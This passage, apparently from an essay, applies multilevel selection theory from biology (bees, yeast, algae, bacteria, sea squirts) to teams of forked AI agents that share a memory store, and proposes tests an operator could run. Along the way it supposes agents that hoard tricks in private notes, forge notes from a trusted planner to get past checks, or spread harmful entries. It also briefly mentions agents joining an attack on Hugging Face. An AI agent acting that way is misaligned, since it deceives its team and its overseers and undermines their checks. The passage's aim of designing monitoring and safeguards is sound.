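An alternative called contextual analysis deals with this problem by predicting each agent's success from both its own trait and its collective's average. For the search method, the collective's average has no effect once we account for the agent's own trait. For the contributors, contributing reduces an agent's successors by 0.5, while moving from a collective with no contributors to one full of them adds two. The total of 0.055 then splits into 0.18 for the collective's effect and −0.125 for the agent's own trait. The Price equation gives a smaller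 figure of 0.135 for selection between collectives because it subtracts the successors that A's many contributors lose by contributing.

A weakness of contextual analysis is that it can indicate selection between groups that all produce the same number of offspring, as the firm's teams would under a fixed headcount. Many biologists think selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level. The Price equation suits Clarke's definition better, since the definition depends on where the differences in reproduction lie. But *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of this debate, correctly argues that the algebra alone doesn't identify the cause. An operator can investigate the cause directly by moving agents between teams at random. If the moved agents do as well as before, the teams weren't causing the differences in reproduction.

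### What to record about real agents

*Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* applies the Price equation in both ways to a simulated population, in which selection within colonies tended to work against altruists. An operator could do the same with working agents, but would need a log of:

- each agent's parent, its team, and when it started and stopped;
- its instructions and private memory at the start;
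- the notes it wrote, and which agents later used them;
- each new team's parent team or teams, and the store it received;
- every decision to fork or stop an agent or a team, and who made it.

The third item is needed because the number of notes is a bad measure of contribution. An agent that writes 50 useless notes wastes its teammates' time reading them.

If all the agents run on identical weights, any heritable differences between them must be in their instructions or private memory, since the whole team reads the live store. One agent might contribute because its private memory contains the line "write down the cause of every bug you fix", which its forks will inherit. Another might contribute for a week only because it happened to get the interesting bugs, and its forks won't inherit that luck. The operator can tell the two cases apart by forking both agents and giving the forks the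 same jobs.

Memory also complicates the equation. Shelton and Michod include a third term for changes in the members' own traits between one generation and the next, and note that biologists often assume it to be zero. That is reasonable for many genes, but agents change their behaviour by reading. Suppose one in ten of the contributors' successors reads in a note that contributing is a waste of time, and stops. The third term is then −0.093, the total falls from 0.055 to −0.038, and the contributors' share drops to 0.48 instead of rising to 0.53. Selection is the same with or without the note, but an operator who left out the third term would wrongly conclude that selection had turned against contributors.

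### Mats that improved while their cells declined

Some biologists have looked for a simpler sign of a transition than a full account of selection at both levels, namely that the collective's fitness rises while the fitness of its parts falls. Michod and Nedelcu (2003), in *On the Reorganization of Fitness During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, proposed that a group's fitness is at first the average of its members' fitness but becomes "decoupled" from it as the transition proceeds. They argued that cooperation transfers fitness from the members to the group, because it lowers the members' fitness and raises the group's. The members may keep multiplying, but this then contributes to the group's fitness.

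In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) reported what looked like this pattern in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some mutants make a glue that holds dividing cells together in a mat on the surface of the broth, where there is oxygen. Making glue takes resources, and further mutations soon produce smooth cells that make none but still benefit from the mat. As these free riders multiply, the mat weakens and eventually collapses.

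Free riders might also be useful, since a smooth cell can leave and start a mat elsewhere if a mutation turns its glue production back on. Hammerschmidt and colleagues therefore tested a life cycle that depended on them:

1. A single colony of glue-making cells founded a mat in a small glass vial.
2. After six days, the line survived only if the mat was intact and had produced smooth cells.
3. The smooth cells alone went into fresh broth for three days, and had to produce glue-makers again.
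4. One colony of the commonest glue-making type founded the next mat.

In a first attempt, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats hadn't produced smooth cells in time. The main experiment divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population replaced it, so successful lines could reproduce. About five of the eight lines in each population needed replacing every generation. A comparison treatment was the same except that glue-makers founded both stages and the experimenters discarded the smooth cells.

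After ten generations, Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared evolved lines with ancestral ones. They measured a line's fitness by how many offspring mats it left in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness by how many cells its mats contained after the six-day stage.

| | Smooth cells founded the second stage | Smooth cells discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of lines | Rose (*P* = 0.039) | Rose (*P* < 0.0001) |
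| Fitness of cells | Fell (*P* = 0.0027) | Rose (*P* = 0.036) |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less frequent |

(*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if evolution had made no difference.)

When the experimenters discarded the smooth cells, better cells were enough to explain the better mats. When smooth cells were part of the life cycle, the lines improved even though their mats held fewer cells, and how readily a line switched between the two types predicted its success. In one population this switching became very efficient. A mutation in a DNA-repair gene made copying errors more common, including in a run of seven identical DNA letters in a gene that controls the glue. Adding a letter turned the glue off, and removing it turned the glue back on. The repair mutation arose in one line, whose descendants took over all eight places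 in the population.

### Why the two cannot diverge over the same period

Three of the four researchers who ran that experiment later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which argues that the fitness of cells and collectives can't really decouple. The paper points out that the experiment measured the mats over a whole life cycle but the cells only within one stage of it. Following the cells through the full cycle would have been practically impossible.

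Their proof sorts collectives into size classes. At each step, a fixed proportion of the collectives in each class grow, shrink, die or stay the same, and collectives also release single members that found new ones. The exact proportions hardly matter. Given enough time, the population settles into a stable mix of sizes in which every class grows by the same factor, λ, at each step. If *c*ᵢ is the number of collectives in class *i*, and each of them has *k*ᵢ members, then

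number of collectives = Σ *c*ᵢ

number of members = Σ *k*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Once every *c*ᵢ grows by the factor λ, both sums do too, so the collectives and their members have the same long-run growth rate, ln λ. For example, if 100 teams contain 1,000 agents and a month later there are 120 teams in the same mix of sizes, there must be 1,200 agents, so both teams and agents have grown by 20 per cent.

The firm's fast and slow teams show how the illusion arises. Between Monday and Friday, the fast team's agents multiply fourfold and the slow team's only twofold. But over successive Mondays, a fast lineage stays at ten agents in one team, while a slow lineage grows from ten agents in one team to 20 in two and then 40 in four. Over whole weeks, the slow agents have exactly the same fitness advantage over the fast agents as the slow teams have over the fast teams. A count that stops on Friday makes the fast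 agents look fitter because it includes all 40 of the fast team's agents, most of which contribute nothing to later weeks.

Bourrat gives one exception, in which collectives can change size without limit. For example, one kind of team might always leave two new teams that together have three times as many agents as it had, while another kind leaves three new teams that together have twice as many. Each round, the first kind multiplies its agents faster and the second multiplies its teams faster. But if every team starts with ten agents, by the sixth round the first kind has more than 110 agents per team and the second has less than one. Real teams would reach a size limit long before that.

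Okasha maintains that the two kinds of multilevel selection are different processes in nature. Bourrat replies that they are two perspectives on one process, because a collective that consists only of its parts can't have long-run success that its parts do not share. I find this convincing for cells, but a team of agents also has a shared memory store, which the firm can copy separately from the agents. It could give copies of team A's store to three new teams and staff them all with forks of team B's agents. Team A's store would then have three descendants and its agents none. Bourrat says such mismatches are unsurprising because the two counts track different things. Before comparing a team's success with its agents' success, we therefore have to check that the agents and the store have descendants in the same teams.

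### What falling fitness in the parts can still show

Michod's later work gives the claim a different meaning. Shelton and Michod compare a cell's fitness in its group with its counterfactual fitness, the fitness it would have if it lived alone. In their model of algae, a cell divides its resources between growing and staying alive, and a solitary cell does best with some of each. Larger colonies protect their cells, which changes the best balance. As cells adapt to life in a colony, the colony's fitness and their own actual fitness rise. Their counterfactual fitness falls, because the new balance is worse for a cell living alone.

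Bourrat and colleagues accept that such a comparison can reveal tradeoffs between life alone and life in a group, but they object to the idea that fitness moves from one level to the other, because a quantity that exists only in an imagined situation can't be transferred. They prefer to look for collectives that have escaped their ancestors' tradeoffs. The paper's referees pointed out that Michod had already accepted that actual fitness can't decouple, and they defended the counterfactual measure. In snowflake yeast, for example, some mutations make clusters more successful but slow cell growth. Such a mutation wouldn't benefit a solitary cell, so its spread is good evidence of selection on clusters. The referees considered neither this kind of evidence nor an escape from ancestral tradeoffs necessary or sufficient for a transition.

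The counterfactual measure is weaker evidence for agents than for yeast. Shelton and Michod assume that, chance and linked traits aside, only selection on groups can make cells worse at living alone. This assumption can fail for agents because an operator can produce the same effect with one instruction. An agent told to wait for the planner's approval before every repair will do badly without a planner, even if there has been no selection between teams. Before treating poor solitary performance as a sign of such selection, we would need to see in the log that it developed over generations of teams and that the teams in which it developed founded more new teams.

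Fitness measured only inside the collective is also useful, because it shows which agents would take over a team if nothing intervened, much as a tumour's growth rate shows which cells are taking over a body. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the most informative result is that the tendency to produce smooth cells evolved in opposite directions in the two treatments. That comparison follows one trait under two sets of rules and doesn't require comparing a cell's fitness with a mat's. Because the experimenters made smooth cells a condition of survival in one treatment, the result shows that selection between lines can shape their cells, but not that such selection would arise on its own.

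To find out whether teams are becoming individuals, an operator should therefore compute both terms of the Price equation over complete team life cycles and repeat this for several generations. If the within-team term shrinks towards zero while the between-team term stays large, selection is shifting to the teams. If both terms shrink, the agents may have become alike in the measured trait, both within and across teams, which leaves no selection on it at either level.

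## Testing whether competition among the agents is suppressed

Selection within a team can be weak because something suppresses competition among the agents, or because the agents never had anything to compete for. The within-team term of the Price equation is small in both cases, so to tell them apart, the operator has to look at how the team works and what happens when conditions change.

Bourke distinguishes potential from actual conflict. Two members of a group are in potential conflict if different outcomes would be best for their genes, and the conflict becomes actual when it affects their behaviour, for example when they fight. In a colony whose queen has mated with several males, a worker's genes would do better if the colony raised her full sisters as new queens instead of her half-sisters. But workers can't tell them apart well enough to act on the difference, so the conflict remains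 potential. Conflict in this sense doesn't require motives, so a tumour can be in conflict with the body, and an agent can be in conflict with its team whatever goals its training gave it.

### What agents in one team compete for

Agents on a team share a computing budget. If the software-repair firm gives a team $1,000 a week, an agent that runs every test ten times spends money that its teammates could have spent on other bugs.

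The agents also compete to be forked. The firm forks the agents that fixed the most bugs, so an agent can gain by taking the easy bugs and leaving the hard ones, or by keeping a useful trick in its private notes. Competition over forking matters most for evolution, because a larger share of the budget affects the next generation only if it leads to more forks.

Space and trust in the shared memory are scarce as well. If the store holds 4,000 notes and an agent has room to read 20 before a job, every note it reads keeps another one out. An agent gains when others read and believe its notes, particularly if the firm counts how often teammates use them. A note that begins "read this before anything else" may be read often even if it is useless. Notes can also compete independently of the agents that wrote them, since a note that gets into every summary can outlast its author by many generations.

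### Why identical weights do not remove the conflict

A tumour has almost the same genome as the body around it. Bourke explains that the two are in conflict because the body's eggs or sperm do not share the mutations that make the tumour grow.

Suppose one of ten forked agents has acquired the line "keep good tricks to yourself" in its private memory. All ten have the same weights, but the other nine have no copy of the line, so helping them does nothing to spread it. In Hamilton's rule, the agents' relatedness is 1 for the weights and close to zero for the line. Selection can act only on the line, because the weights don't vary.

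Identical weights can even make agents compete. If the firm tells two identical forks that it will keep only the one with the higher score, both may stop adding what they learn to the shared memory, because they respond to the same instruction in the same way. The team then loses that information, even though selection has no inherited difference between the forks to act on.

Animal cells also started with an advantage that agents lack. Bourke points out that their single-celled ancestors had already brought several internal conflicts under control. One was between the genes in the cell's nucleus and those in its mitochondria, the structures that supply its energy. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent limits that conflict. A new team has similar protection if it takes its store from one parent team, but not if the firm pools the stores of several teams.

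### Founding from one cell and from one saved state

Snowflake yeast shows that a bottleneck can do much to suppress competition among cells without any other safeguard. When a connection in one of its branched clusters breaks, a whole branch separates and forms a new cluster. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* notes that every cell in the branch descends from the cell at its base. Even a large offspring cluster has therefore, in effect, passed through a single cell.

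The paper compares this with cells that clump together at random. If half the cells in a 16-cell snowflake cluster carry a new mutation, the cluster sorts the two types completely into separate offspring. If a random clump with the same mix sheds pieces of up to eight cells, only 0.6 per cent of the possible pieces consist entirely of mutants. Once some clusters contain only mutants, selection between clusters can act on the mutation, whether it helps or harms them. Snowflake yeast therefore needs no special adaptation against free riders.

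Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, tested the effect of the bottleneck directly. They engineered two yeast strains that differed in only two genes. One grew as snowflakes, and the other formed flocs, loose clumps that cells of different lineages could join. For 24 weeks, they repeatedly gave 20 populations of each strain a day to grow and then kept only the yeast that sank quickly, which favoured large groups. They then had the evolved yeast compete with its ancestors.

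| Average advantage over the ancestor | Snowflakes | Flocs |
|---|---|---|
| While growing | 5.5% | 24% |
| While sinking | 28% | 3% (could be chance) |
| Over the whole cycle | 7% | 15% |

On their own, the evolved flocs sank 12 times as fast as their ancestors. This hardly helped them in competition, probably because evolved and ancestral cells joined the same clumps and sank together. Selection therefore acted mainly on groups in the snowflakes and mainly on cells in the flocs. But the flocs improved more overall, so a bottleneck can shift selection to groups without making a population adapt faster.

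The earlier example of agents that contribute notes shows the same shift. Suppose the firm copies each team of ten from a single agent's saved state, and half of these founding agents are contributors. Half the teams then consist entirely of contributors and half entirely of free riders. As before, each agent leaves 1 + 2*p* successors, minus 0.5 if it contributes, where *p* is its team's share of contributors.

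| | Team of contributors | Team of free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Successors per agent | 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Successors per team | 25 | 10 |

Contributors leave 25 of every 35 successors, so their share rises from 0.50 to 0.71 in one round. The within-collective term is zero because no agent differs from its teammates. If the firm also founds every later team from one agent, the share reaches 0.86 after two rounds and 0.94 after three. In the mixed teams of the earlier example, the contributors' share rose more slowly and soon fell.

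A bottleneck makes a team uniform only at the start. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of acquiring a line that makes it a free rider. After 30 days, about 26 per cent of ten-agent teams will have had at least one such change, and after a year about 97 per cent.

The bottleneck also has to include the store. If the firm founds a team from one agent but gives it all the notes that the parent team's ten agents wrote, any harmful notes pass through too. But leaving the store behind may lose something valuable. Pentz and colleagues found that chance influenced the evolution of snowflakes much more than that of flocs, because a rare useful mutation in snowflakes is confined to a few clusters. Similarly, if one agent in ten has a useful habit and the firm picks the founder at random, the new team has a 90 per cent chance of starting without it.

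### Policing in beehives and checks on entries

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay if nothing stops them. In large colonies the expected share is

(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the relatedness between workers. If *r* were 1, as in a clone, no workers should lay. If the queen has mated once, *r* is 0.75 and the share is 14 per cent. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which lowers *r* to 0.3 and raises the share to 54 per cent. In real colonies with a queen, only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of workers reproduce.

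The difference is mostly due to policing, in which workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how many eggs they destroy. The queen in each colony had only one form of an enzyme, while most of her workers also had a different form from their fathers. Since a fresh egg contains its mother's forms of the enzyme, any egg with a form the queen lacked had to come from a worker. Visscher found such a form in eight of the 413 eggs from combs checked every two hours, but in only four of the 1,549 from combs left overnight.

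Visscher also put workers' eggs into two of the colonies, where they disappeared at about 2.6 per cent a minute, so half were gone in under half an hour. From these figures, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of all male eggs, although anything from 4 to 14 per cent would fit the data. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Workers therefore continually compete to reproduce, even though this has almost no effect on the next generation.

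Competition also returns when policing stops. In honeybee colonies without a queen, about 40 per cent of the workers lay eggs, and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies.

Policing can also stop workers from attempting selfish acts. *When Resistance Is Useless* calls it acquiescence when individuals evolve to attempt such acts less often because other members will probably defeat them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that in a comparison of ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Members' interests may therefore still conflict even when none of them acts selfishly.

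Biologists disagree about why worker insects police each other's reproduction. One explanation is that when a queen has mated several times, her workers are more closely related to her sons than to each other's sons. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species and found no significant link between relatedness and who produced the males. They suggested that policing mainly prevents the waste that occurs when workers lay eggs instead of working. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe a later analysis of over 100 species that did find more policing where relatedness favoured it. Both causes probably matter, but the efficiency argument is easier to apply to AI agents, because a firm has reason to stop wasteful competition even among perfect copies.

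The software counterpart is a separate agent or fixed rule that checks what agents write to the store and removes entries that are false or benefit only their author. Speed matters more than in a hive, because an entry can do harm as soon as another agent reads it. A bee egg takes about three days to hatch, so workers have time to find it. At the rate Visscher measured, 77 per cent of harmful entries would still be in the store after ten minutes. The store should therefore hold new entries back until they pass the check.

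Cheaters can also evade checks. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes rare honeybee workers that produce queen-like chemicals, which presumably help their eggs escape destruction. In the common wasp, one hormone seems to control both fertility and the chemical marks on a queen's eggs, which should make such cheating harder. Like these honeybee workers, an agent could disguise itself by forging a note from a trusted planner. A false signature in the text won't help if the system running the agents records the author of every entry.

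A checker that itself competes to be forked could gain by removing its rivals' useful notes. A checker forked from the agent that wrote an entry may also miss the same mistakes that agent missed. The firm should at least not choose which checkers to fork by comparing their scores with those of the agents they check.

### Limits on who may join and who may write

A colony of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse with a neighbour only if the two share at least one variant of a particular recognition gene. The gene has so many variants that unrelated colonies rarely match. Fusion joins the two colonies' blood vessels, and the stem cells that make eggs and sperm can then move from one colony to the other.

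Fentress and De Tomaso (2023), in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, found that in 15 per cent of the fusible pairs they tested, one colony's stem cells took over completely, so that every testis they sampled in both colonies came from the winner. The same colony won when they repeated the pairing with fresh pieces, and earlier work had shown that the ability to win is heritable. Stem cells from winners also migrated faster in the laboratory, although this correlation doesn't prove that speed makes them win.

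The losing colony's body keeps growing and feeding, but it produces another colony's sperm. Something similar could happen in a team of agents without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm lends a team a very good coder from elsewhere, and for several Fridays every replacement is a fork of that coder. The team may repair software as well as ever, even though its next generation will descend entirely from the visitor. The visitor can be working normally, just as the winning cells in *Botryllus* are normal stem cells, not tumour cells.

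Separating two joined colonies may come too late to stop one from dominating the other. Fentress and De Tomaso note that the winner's dominance can last for years after surgical separation. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes colonies that were joined for only a few days and still had some offspring from the other colony's cells through 15 weekly rounds of budding. Similarly, withdrawing a visiting agent's access does not remove the notes it has already written or the forks it has left.

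The firm therefore needs separate permissions for writing to the store and for being forked. It could let the visitor read the notes and fix bugs, but hold the visitor's entries for checking and exclude it from the Friday choice of which agents to fork.

The recognition gene in *Botryllus* may not have evolved to prevent takeovers. *Evolution of Allorecognition in the Tunicata* suggests that such systems may either protect colonies from foreign stem cells or help separated pieces of one colony find each other and reconnect. Access rules in software also usually exist for reasons other than limiting competition, such as privacy, but they can still limit it.

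An experiment with a fungus gives direct evidence that limits on joining can protect cooperation. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) let two variants of *Neurospora crassa* evolve, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that could not fuse, but spore production in the other lines fell to about a third on average, because mutants spread that invested less in the shared body and did well when they fused with cooperators.

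Results from social amoebae are less consistent. These are single cells that gather into a stalked fruiting body when they starve. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* reports that many lineages that evolved in mixed groups lost the ability to form fruiting bodies by themselves, and that most of those tested could exploit their ancestors. In contrast, *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* found that strains fared differently in mixed and unmixed groups for reasons other than cheating. Different behavior in mixed teams would therefore not be enough to show that some agents are free riders.

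### Short-lived workers and agents that end after a task

A worker insect has less to gain from trying to replace the queen if it is unlikely to outlive her. Bourke notes that in small colonies, queens have shorter lives relative to their workers and each worker has fewer rivals to replace the queen. Workers in small colonies may therefore evolve to keep the ability to mate and take over. Workers in large colonies are less likely to succeed, so they benefit less from keeping that ability.

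The firm can shorten its agents' lives by starting each one from the same saved state and ending it after one repair. This gives the agents little time to diverge. The researcher Carl Shulman's proposal to delete copies before they diverge relies on the same idea. But the rule has to apply to every agent regardless of its score. The firm's Friday replacements also shorten some agents' lives, but they create competition because they end only the two worst performers.

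Short lives also fail to suppress competition if the part that carries inherited differences survives. *Botryllus* replaces all the bodies in a colony every week, but its stem cells migrate from the old bodies to the new ones, so a takeover can continue for years. The shared memory can have the same effect in a team of agents, because an agent that runs for an hour may write a note that its successors follow for months.

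### How one harmful entry can reach every agent

A live store reduces competition by spreading useful tricks to every agent, but a harmful entry spreads in the same way.

Suppose each of ten agents writes 40 notes a week, and one note in 1,000 is harmful and passes every check. An agent with a private store has about a 4 per cent chance each week of adding a harmful note to it. A live store shared by all ten agents receives 400 notes a week, so the chance is about 33 per cent, and all ten may read the note. If the firm then sets up three new teams of ten with full copies of the store, the note can reach 40 agents.

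Transmissible cancer is the nearest biological case. An ordinary tumour dies with the animal it grew in, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves that began in one animal's body cells and then spread from animal to animal. These cancers have accumulated mutations and undergone selection over many generations, so they are Darwinian populations of their own.

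A harmful entry is like a transmissible cancer if it starts inside one team and passes to others when the firm copies or pools their memory stores. Its copies form a Darwinian population only if agents rewrite them in different ways and some versions get copied more than others. A false note that agents copy word for word can do a lot of damage without evolving. Unlike a cancer cell, an entry can't copy itself, so its spread depends on what agents and operators do with it.

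*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* identifies the spread of outdated entries as one of the failures of shared stores. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, one agent recovered after another overwrote its correct answer, because it still had its own record of its work. A new agent reading the store would not have had that record. Some private memory can therefore protect a team against bad entries, but it also preserves the differences on which competition depends.

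The message board that OpenAI's agents built reached far more agents than any of these teams contain, but METR's counts do not show how many joined the attack on Hugging Face because of something they read there.

### Offering an agent a gain at the team's expense

The firm can test whether competition is suppressed by offering an agent a gain that harms its team and following the result over several generations. It could take 100 isolated test teams of ten contributors and, in each, add a line to one agent's private memory telling it to stop writing notes and take another job. In 100 comparison teams, it could add a harmless line to measure how far a line spreads by chance. It would then track both lines through every fork and new team.

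The table shows the expected share of agents with the selfish line under the contributor rule, if successful teams found proportionally more new ones.

| How the firm founds new teams | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the parent team's mixture of agents | 10% | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| From one randomly chosen agent | 10% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

The free rider's line gains in the first round either way, because every team starts with nine contributors for it to exploit. With single founders, about 12 of the next 100 teams consist entirely of free riders, and each leaves only 10 successors for every 25 left by a team of contributors. A test that stopped after one round would miss this later disadvantage. If the line's gain disappears when the team ends, the line resembles an ordinary tumour, but if the gain persists in new teams, it is more like a transmissible cancer.

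The firm should then repeat the test without the safeguard, as Bastiaans and colleagues did when they compared fungi that could fuse with fungi that could not. Comparing the two results helps show why the agents in a team don't compete.

| With the safeguard | Without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The line dies out | The line spreads | The safeguard suppresses the conflict |
| The line spreads | The line spreads | The safeguard does not work |
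| The line does not spread | The line does not spread | There is no conflict over this gain, or another safeguard is at work |

Honeybees fit the first row, since many more workers lay eggs once policing stops. The third row needs more care, because a selfish line can't spread if nobody ever forks an agent. Ten agents that run for only an afternoon may cooperate perfectly before any conflict has had a chance to arise. We couldn't tell from their result how they would behave if the firm began to fork the best scorers, so the test has to include forking and run for several generations.

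Conflict can also disappear after it has arisen. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* (González-Forero and Peña, 2021) models an insect mother that makes her daughters help her raise more young. If a helper gives up her own chance to breed, her mother loses one breeding daughter and gains some extra ones. The mother is equally related to all her daughters, so she benefits if the help adds more than one. The helper's relatedness to herself is 1 but to a full sister is only 0.5, so she benefits only if the help adds more than two. If the help adds 1.5 daughters on average, mother and helper are in conflict. If the mother uses the help to become more fertile until it adds 2.5, both gain, and daughters no longer benefit from resisting.

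Rules for agents could have the same history. The firm might at first have to make every agent write notes, even though this lowers the agent's own score. Once the store is good enough, writing notes might save each agent more time than it takes, and a line telling agents to stop writing them would no longer spread even without the rule. An investigator would need the log of earlier generations to tell whether that conflict had ended or had never existed.

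## Testing for division of labour and a reproductive line

The next test is about which agents do which work and which of them leave descendants. It is needed because a team without internal conflict may still have no agent that gives up as much for the team as a skin cell does for its body. A skin cell will never found another animal, while an agent that writes notes for its teammates gives up only some of its time.

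Bourke distinguishes non-reproductive division of labour, in which members divide tasks, from reproductive division of labour, in which they divide reproduction. Partners, clerks and receptionists in a law firm do different work, but all of them can have children. Bees divide reproduction as well as work, because the queen lays nearly all the eggs. Only reproductive division of labour removes some members from selection within the group. An operator who gives ten agents ten job titles divides only their tasks.

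### From *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*

The volvocine algae, a group of freshwater green algae, are the best guide to how some cells came to specialise in reproduction. Living species range from single cells to colonies of thousands, with several in between. Most of the cell counts below come from *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity* (Lindsey, Knoll and colleagues, 2024), and the range for *Eudorina* comes from *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation* (Davison, Nedelcu and colleagues, 2025).

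| Alga | Cells in a colony | Cells that can found a new colony |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | 1 |
| *Gonium* | 8–32 | All |
| *Eudorina elegans* | 4–32 | All |
| *Astrephomene gubernaculifera* | 32 or 64 | About 30 or 60 |
| *Pleodorina californica* | 128 | More than 70 |
| *Volvox carteri* | About 2,000–6,000 | About 8 |

In *Gonium* and *Eudorina*, every cell swims with two whip-like flagella, grows, and then divides into a daughter colony. In *Volvox carteri*, thousands of cells, the soma, swim and die without reproducing, while about eight large cells, the germ line, never swim but produce the next generation. A cell's size in the embryo decides its fate, and cells smaller than eight thousandths of a millimetre become soma. *Pleodorina* has some sterile cells, but its reproductive cells also swim until they begin to divide.

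The algae have a mechanical reason for this arrangement. Michod, Viossat and colleagues (2006), in *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity*, explain that the structures anchoring a cell's flagella also have a role in cell division. A cell can divide at most five times while its flagella still work, producing at most 32 cells. A colony with daughters of more than 32 cells would stop swimming while it reproduced, unless some of its cells kept beating their flagella and never reproduced.

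Michod (2006) points out in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* that the cells of a volvocine colony all descend from one cell, yet only the larger colonies have a sterile soma. Close kinship therefore does not explain why *Volvox* has a sterile soma and *Gonium* does not. Simpson (2012) notes in *The evolutionary history of division of labour* that many colonial and social animals show no division of labour after up to 500 million years. Being copies of one agent does not by itself make ten forks more likely to resemble *Volvox* than *Gonium*.

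### Two specialists against two generalists

Michod's explanation depends on how much a cell gains by concentrating on one thing. A group has to survive and to reproduce, so the model multiplies the two:

group success = (total reproduction) × (total survival work)

Suppose a group has two parts, and each part puts a share *x* of its effort into reproduction and 1 − *x* into survival work. A group that neglects either activity scores zero. In a pair of specialists, one part only reproduces and the other only does survival work, while in a pair of generalists, each part divides its effort equally. Which pair does better depends on how output rises with effort.

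| Output from an effort of *x* | Two specialists | Two generalists |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² (accelerating returns) | (1 + 0) × (0 + 1) = 1 | (0.25 + 0.25) × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 |
| *x* (constant returns) | (1 + 0) × (0 + 1) = 1 | (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 |
| √*x* (diminishing returns) | (1 + 0) × (0 + 1) = 1 | (√0.5 + √0.5) × (√0.5 + √0.5) = 2 |

Specialists do better than generalists when returns accelerate, because half the effort on a task then yields only a quarter of the full output. When returns diminish, half the effort yields about 71 per cent of the full output, and generalists do twice as well as specialists.

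Neither specialist could succeed alone. If *b* is a part's reproduction and *v* its survival work, its own success would be *v* × *b*, which is zero for both specialists. Michod relates the two levels with a formula that uses averages instead of totals:

group success = average success of the parts − Cov(*v*, *b*)

For the two specialists, the average is 0 and the covariance is −0.25, so the group scores 0.25. This is a quarter of the 1 in the table, because averaging over two parts halves both factors. The group's whole score comes from the negative covariance, which means that each part is strong where the other is weak.

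Michod also simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six, with accelerating returns. In each generation, more successful groups contributed more cells to the next set of groups. After 100 generations, nearly every cell either only reproduced or only did survival work. The best possible cell living alone had a success of 0.092, about half that of these groups. The model assumes no selection among cells within a group, so it applies to groups that have already suppressed internal competition.

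Returns on reproductive effort can accelerate when a cell needs a minimum effort to produce any offspring. A volvocine cell, for example, must grow many times larger before it can divide into a colony. Michod and colleagues show that if returns are otherwise constant, any such minimum favours specialists. If returns otherwise diminish, the minimum must exceed a threshold to favour specialists, and sterile cells should then appear before cells that only reproduce. *Pleodorina* fits this prediction, since it has sterile cells but its reproductive cells also contribute to swimming.

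An experiment suggests that the necessary trade-off can evolve quickly. In *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* (2021), Bernardes, John and colleagues kept single-celled *Chlamydomonas* with a predator for about 500 generations. The algae evolved to grow in groups, and their trade-off between survival and reproduction had the shape that favours specialists.

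### What makes returns accelerate for agents

Michod's arithmetic also applies to tasks within a team, provided that the team needs both tasks and can't replace one with more of the other. Suppose two agents have ten hours each to repair and test a client's software, and each agent must read for three hours before starting each task. Two specialists, one on each task, do seven productive hours of each, which scores 7 × 7 = 49. Two generalists each spend five hours on each task, including three hours of reading, so together they do four productive hours of each and score 4 × 4 = 16.

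A good shared memory reduces the specialists' advantage. If the notes in the store cut the reading to half an hour per task, the specialists score 9.5 × 9.5 = 90 and the generalists 9 × 9 = 81, so the specialists' lead shrinks from about threefold to 11 per cent. A live store makes specialising less worthwhile, even though it also makes coordination easier.

Switching between tasks also takes extra work. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* mentions the time that insects lose when tasks are in different places, and the possible mental effort of changing tasks. An agent that moves from the payment code to the login code has to load new files and work out again what matters in them. A long context adds to the benefit of staying on one task, because an agent that has spent a day on the payment code can still see its failed attempts.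 The benefit stops growing once the context window is full. Training separate weights for each role could make returns accelerate even more, since training takes a lot of compute and is only worthwhile if the agent then does a lot of the same work.

Giving an agent a job title doesn't make the returns to specialization accelerate, because telling it that it is a tester helps it as much on its first test as on its hundredth. Running ten agents in parallel doesn't either, because the work finishes sooner whether or not each agent does every kind of job. An agent with fixed weights improves with practice only if it keeps a record of what it has learned, and if that record goes into the live shared memory, its teammates benefit as much as it does.

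Specialists can also appear without accelerating returns. Cooper, Frost and colleagues identify two other routes in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*. Members may already differ in what they are good at, as a planner and a coder from different developers do. Or specialising may be beneficial only when both helpers and reproducers do it, because the extra help goes mainly to the members that reproduce. In their models of structured groups, members also needed a way to settle who took which role, and this coordination had to evolve before or alongside the division of labour. An operator can assign roles to agents with a one-sentence instruction, so agents may divide their work in conditions where cells could not.

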